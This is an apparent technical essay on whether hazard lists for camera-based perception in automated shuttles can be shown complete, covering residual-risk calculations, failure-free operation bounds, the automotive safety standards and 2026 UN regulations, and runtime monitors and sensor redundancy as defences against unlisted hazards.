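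Bloomfield and colleagues regard such calculations as a research topic. In many cases, they expect reviewers to work on each doubt until the reviewers judge it insignificant. They call the doubts "defeaters" and write them into the safety case so that whoever accepts the risk can see them. Because completeness is hard to justify, they suggest consulting a broader range of experts and running more simulations. A simulator can reveal that low sun and wet asphalt are dangerous together only if its programmers have modelled both.

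### Why a count of missing entries is not a risk

Even a correct count of missing hazards leaves out how often the system meets each one and how often it then fails. The risk depends on both:

Dangerous failures per hour = sum, over all missing hazards, of (encounters per hour × chance that an encounter causes a dangerous failure)

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 visual hazards can affect the shuttle. List A omits 40 rare hazards, and list B omits only one common hazard, such as the reflection of shop windows on a wet road.

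| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hazards | 40 | 1 |
| Share of relevant hazards on the list | 96% | 99.9% |
| Encounters with each missing hazard | 1 per million hours | 1 per 50 hours |
| Chance of a dangerous failure at each encounter | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 |
| Dangerous failures from missing hazards | 4 per million hours | 40 per million hours |

List B's gap causes ten times as many dangerous failures as list A's, even though list B looks better by any count of entries. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would have 16 such failures a year because of list B's gap and between one and two because of list A's.

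Weighting failures by severity can reverse the ranking. If the failures that list A omits typically involve a missed pedestrian, and those that list B omits only make the shuttle brake sharply, a safety engineer might count each list A failure as 20 times as bad. List A's gaps would then score 80 per million hours, against 40 for list B.

Showing that every missing hazard is rare is also not enough. If list A lacked 4,000 such hazards instead of 40, they would cause 400 dangerous failures per million hours, ten times as many as the common hazard missing from list B. The argument would also need an upper limit on the number of missing hazards, which comparisons between teams can't provide when some hazards are very hard to find.

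Residual risk also comes from listed hazards that the engineers have dealt with badly, so adding the missing entry to list B would not be enough.

### What failure-free operation adds

An operator can put a limit on the rate of dangerous failures without knowing what causes them. If they occur at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of having none in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a failure-free record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

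e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = 2.996 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the bound on the dangerous failure rate is 30 per million hours. If list B's gap existed, the chance of a failure-free record would be e^(−4), or 1.8 per cent, so the operator would very probably have discovered it. With list A's gaps, the chance would be e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. A failure-free record is therefore good evidence against a common hazard that analysts overlooked, but weak evidence against dozens of rare ones.

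| Upper bound to support | Failure-free hours needed | Time for a fleet of 100 shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per million hours | 100,000 | 3 months |
| 4 per million hours | 750,000 | 1.9 years |
| 0.01 per million hours | 300 million | 750 years |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If staff notice only half of all dangerous failures, the bound for a record with no failures doubles to 6/*n*. The operator also needs to know *n*. In comments on draft rules for automated driving, Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, argues that crash counts can't support an informed evaluation without exposure data such as the miles driven.

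The hours also have to be representative, meaning that each condition occurs about as often as it will in the use the claim covers. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls the frequencies of different inputs the operational profile. Its method starts with HAZOP and uses fault trees to break a safety target for the whole system into targets for each component. For a classifier, the target is the probability of misclassifying an input drawn at random from the profile. Engineers can also use a hazard list to decide which conditions to count when they compare past operation with future use.

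A new operating domain can invalidate the bound even if the software stays the same. Suppose the 100,000 hours include only 200 hours of snow. The bound for snow is then 3/200 per hour, or 15,000 dangerous failures per million hours. If the operator moves the shuttles to a town where it snows 5 per cent of the time, snow alone could cause up to 750 per million hours, 25 times the original bound.

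A software update that changes perception also voids the bound, because the fleet logged those hours with the old version. If the fleet receives a retrained detector every week, each version runs for about 7,700 hours, so the bound for the current version never falls below about 390 per million hours. A new camera or a change to the exposure control voids the bound too. An update to the ticket machine doesn't, if the engineers can show that the machine shares nothing with the driving software.

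Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version of the detector on images recorded with the old one and examining every difference in output. This shows how the new version handles those scenes, but it can't cover everything the new version will encounter, because a shuttle that brakes later will record different scenes.

### What the standards require

The main standards for automated driving require a justified process and evidence of acceptable risk, but none requires proof that a hazard list is complete.

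ISO 21448 (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. Thick fog might be a known hazard, while a shop's new video screen is an unknown one until someone thinks of it. Analysis with a list such as CV-HAZOP makes unknown scenarios known, and better engineering makes hazardous ones harmless. The goal of the standard is to minimise the group of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous.

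*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reports that the SOTIF standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no metric for completeness. The methods include long-term vehicle tests, randomised inputs and tests based on field experience. The developer has to judge whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small".

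Birkemeyer and colleagues consider a complete model of the real world both infeasible and essential for calculating residual risk, which they see as a contradiction. The 3/*n* bound partly resolves this contradiction, because it puts an upper limit on the failure rate without requiring a complete hazard list. It doesn't help with rates so low that no fleet could drive enough hours to demonstrate them.

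The standard's definition of a triggering condition is also broader than a typical CV-HAZOP entry. As quoted in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023), it includes cases where several conditions arise gradually and together lead to hazardous behaviour. A developer who considers only single deviations has therefore not covered everything the term includes.

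ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument that covers training data, testing and monitoring in operation. A developer who relies on CV-HAZOP would need this argument particularly for the training data.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. Its definition of the operating domain includes expected objects and events as well as weather and geography. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues prefer this definition to the one in ISO 21448. Under this definition, "dry town roads by day" would give too little detail for deciding which entries to delete from the hazard list.

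ISO/TS 5083:2025 gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of automated driving. Its scope, as reproduced in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, includes activities after deployment.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle forum adopted two texts that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. UN Regulation No. 185 sets conditions for approving vehicles, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States. Neither covers driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so they would not have applied to the Tesla system in the crashes in glare and fog.

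Both texts rely on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft global regulation, under which the manufacturer must show that it has identified and mitigated hazards and that any residual risk is below an "unreasonable risk" threshold. The draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. It does require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and use what they learn to refine the hazards they have identified, which would be unnecessary if the first list had to be complete.

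Regulation No. 185 comes closest to a completeness requirement. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes it as requiring "reasonable coverage" of the operating domain and its boundaries, and requiring the manufacturer to provide the method, metrics and targets it used to judge that coverage. An assessor can reject a safety case whose tests don't reasonably cover foreseeable conditions. Foretellix sells software for measuring such coverage, so it has a commercial reason to stress this part of the regulation, but the wording it quotes is clear.

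The regulation uses "coverage" to mean how well the test scenarios represent driving situations. Like dataset coverage, it can be high even when the manufacturer's list is missing hazards. An assessor should ask where the list of conditions came from before looking at the coverage percentage.

Much also depends on which hazards count as foreseeable. An assessor might excuse a manufacturer for not thinking of a lorry carrying traffic lights before anyone had reported such a case, but not afterwards. A manufacturer that never searches public reports of other companies' failures will find it hard to argue that a published hazard was unforeseeable.

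Authorities may draw this line differently. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), which is meant to harmonise their interpretation, was still a draft when the UN working group prepared to discuss it in September.

Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January 2027, according to Foretellix. It will bind the countries in the underlying agreement that have not opted out (United Nations notice, 2026). Inside Global Tech expects the European Union to add the regulation to its own approval rules (*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

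The United States is less likely to adopt the UN text. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not turn the global regulation into domestic law. But NHTSA is considering similar ideas. In October 2026, it sent the UN group an outline with possible chapters on safety cases and continuous safety monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

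### Is a completeness argument worth making?

Bloomfield and colleagues would base a claim of completeness on structured analysis and review by qualified people, during design and at fixed points after deployment. The best reason for this approach is that a new system has no operating record, and someone still has to decide what to test. Early analysis can also help designers remove a hazard while the system is still easy to change.

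Expert review is partly subjective. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system, and regards such disagreement as legitimate. If so, an expert's approval depends partly on which expert the company asked. The company can still benefit from the disagreement if it pools five separate analyses instead of asking five people to sign the same one.

Like Abrecht and colleagues, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues doubt that people can list the infinite number of conditions on an open road. Siddique adds that new kinds of failure become known only through incidents, often years after engineers have settled the design. On this view, a safety case should rest on measured residual risk, monitoring, and a fallback that works when perception fails.

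One test can represent both fog with a visibility of 100 metres and fog with a visibility of 101 metres, so an infinite number of conditions is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The developer needs to know how often the system will fail in conditions that no test resembles, which can't be worked out from the number of possible conditions.

Measuring the residual risk on public roads also exposes people to it. If the shuttles' true rate of dangerous failures is 4 per million hours, the operator should expect three such failures while trying to collect 750,000 failure-free hours, and the analysis before deployment is the only chance to prevent them.

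A completeness argument may also do harm. A manager who reads that the list contains 95 per cent of hazards may cut the budget for finding the rest, and an engineer may dismiss a strange report because the list is supposed to be complete. Consumer Reports similarly warns that, without meaningful independent evaluation, safety cases in general could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether the system is safe enough.

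The evidence for this harm is indirect. Consumer Reports was commenting on regulation, not hazard lists, and Siddique's figures for how a finished draft narrows an engineer's search are assumptions. A company could look for the effect in its own records. For example, if staff reports of possible new hazards fell from eight to two per 1,000 hours after management approved the completeness claim, while the rate of unexplained perception errors stayed the same, staff would probably have become less willing to look for hazards or report them.

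Without an explicit argument for completeness, someone would still decide that the analysis had gone far enough, but outsiders would have no premises to challenge. Publishing a narrow claim is safer. It should list the sources searched and the unresolved doubts, and expire with the next change to perception or the operating domain. An independent assessor should have the power to reject the claim.

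For a vehicle on public roads, the safety case should mainly argue that the residual risk is acceptable, as the sceptics say, and use the hazard list to justify the choice of tests, monitors and operating limits. If the list then turned out to be incomplete, this would weaken those choices without invalidating the whole case.

### Designs that depend less on the list

Turner describes two ways to defend against unidentified hazards. Engineers can improve identification, or they can build a system with enough independent layers of protection to cope with surprises. Turner concentrates on identification because removing a source of risk is better than adding protection against it. But engineers can't remove fog or low sun from a road, so a camera system needs to rely more on layers of protection than a process plant might.

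A common design adds a safety monitor, a simpler component that watches the vision software and starts a recovery action when something seems wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish three kinds. An environment monitor checks the conditions, a health monitor checks the internal state of the trained model, and a behaviour monitor checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits.

An environment monitor that measures fog helps only if someone has listed fog as a hazard. Other monitors estimate whether an image is unlike the training data, so they can react to a condition that nobody has listed. Engineers have to recalibrate those monitors' thresholds whenever they change the model.

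One type of health monitor makes small changes to the most important features of an image and checks whether the model's output changes. It doesn't need a list of hazards, but a model can be consistently wrong about an object that wasn't in its training data. Its output may then stay the same, and the monitor would report nothing.

A behaviour monitor might reject a pedestrian detection that jumps ten metres between two images, whether the cause is glare, a software fault or something unknown. It will miss errors that look plausible, such as the detector never reporting a parked car.

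Additional sensors can also reduce dependence on the list. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have a precision and recall of 0.9, a majority vote raises both to 0.991. Recall is the share of real objects a sensor finds. But if a shared cause makes all five miss the object in 5 per cent of cases, the majority finds only 0.95 × 0.991, or 94 per cent. Rain will often produce inconsistent errors that the system can notice, but an object missing from everyone's training data may produce the same error in every sensor.

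| Design | Unlisted hazards it may handle | Where it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras alone | Only those that happen not to affect the software | Any other unlisted hazard |
| Cameras with monitors for named conditions | Those that look like a named condition | Hazards with different symptoms |
| Cameras with limits on the output | Those that cause impossible or erratic results | Steady, plausible errors |
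| Cameras and radar with separate software | Those that affect only light | Causes that affect both, such as a badly aligned mounting |
| A slow vehicle that stops for any obstacle | Many errors in recognising what an object is | Objects that no sensor detects |

Every design with a monitor needs a safe recovery action. Slowing down and stopping is often enough for a shuttle in a town, but not if it stops on a level crossing. A monitor that reacts too readily will also stop the shuttle so often that the operator may be tempted to make it less sensitive. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) would have manufacturers describe how a system responds to failures, including any fallback, redundancy or diversity of systems.

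A reviewer can test how much a monitor depends on the list by withholding some hazards from the engineers who design it. Suppose the finished monitor detects the failures from 19 of 20 hazards the engineers knew about, but from only 12 of 20 withheld hazards. If recovery always works, the first detection rate would reduce list B's 40 dangerous failures per million hours to 2, and the second to 16. The second figure is the fairer estimate for a hazard missing from the list, but it may still be too optimistic, because someone had at least thought of the withheld hazards. Because only 20 hazards were withheld, the 95 per cent range for that figure is about 8 to 26 dangerous failures per million hours.
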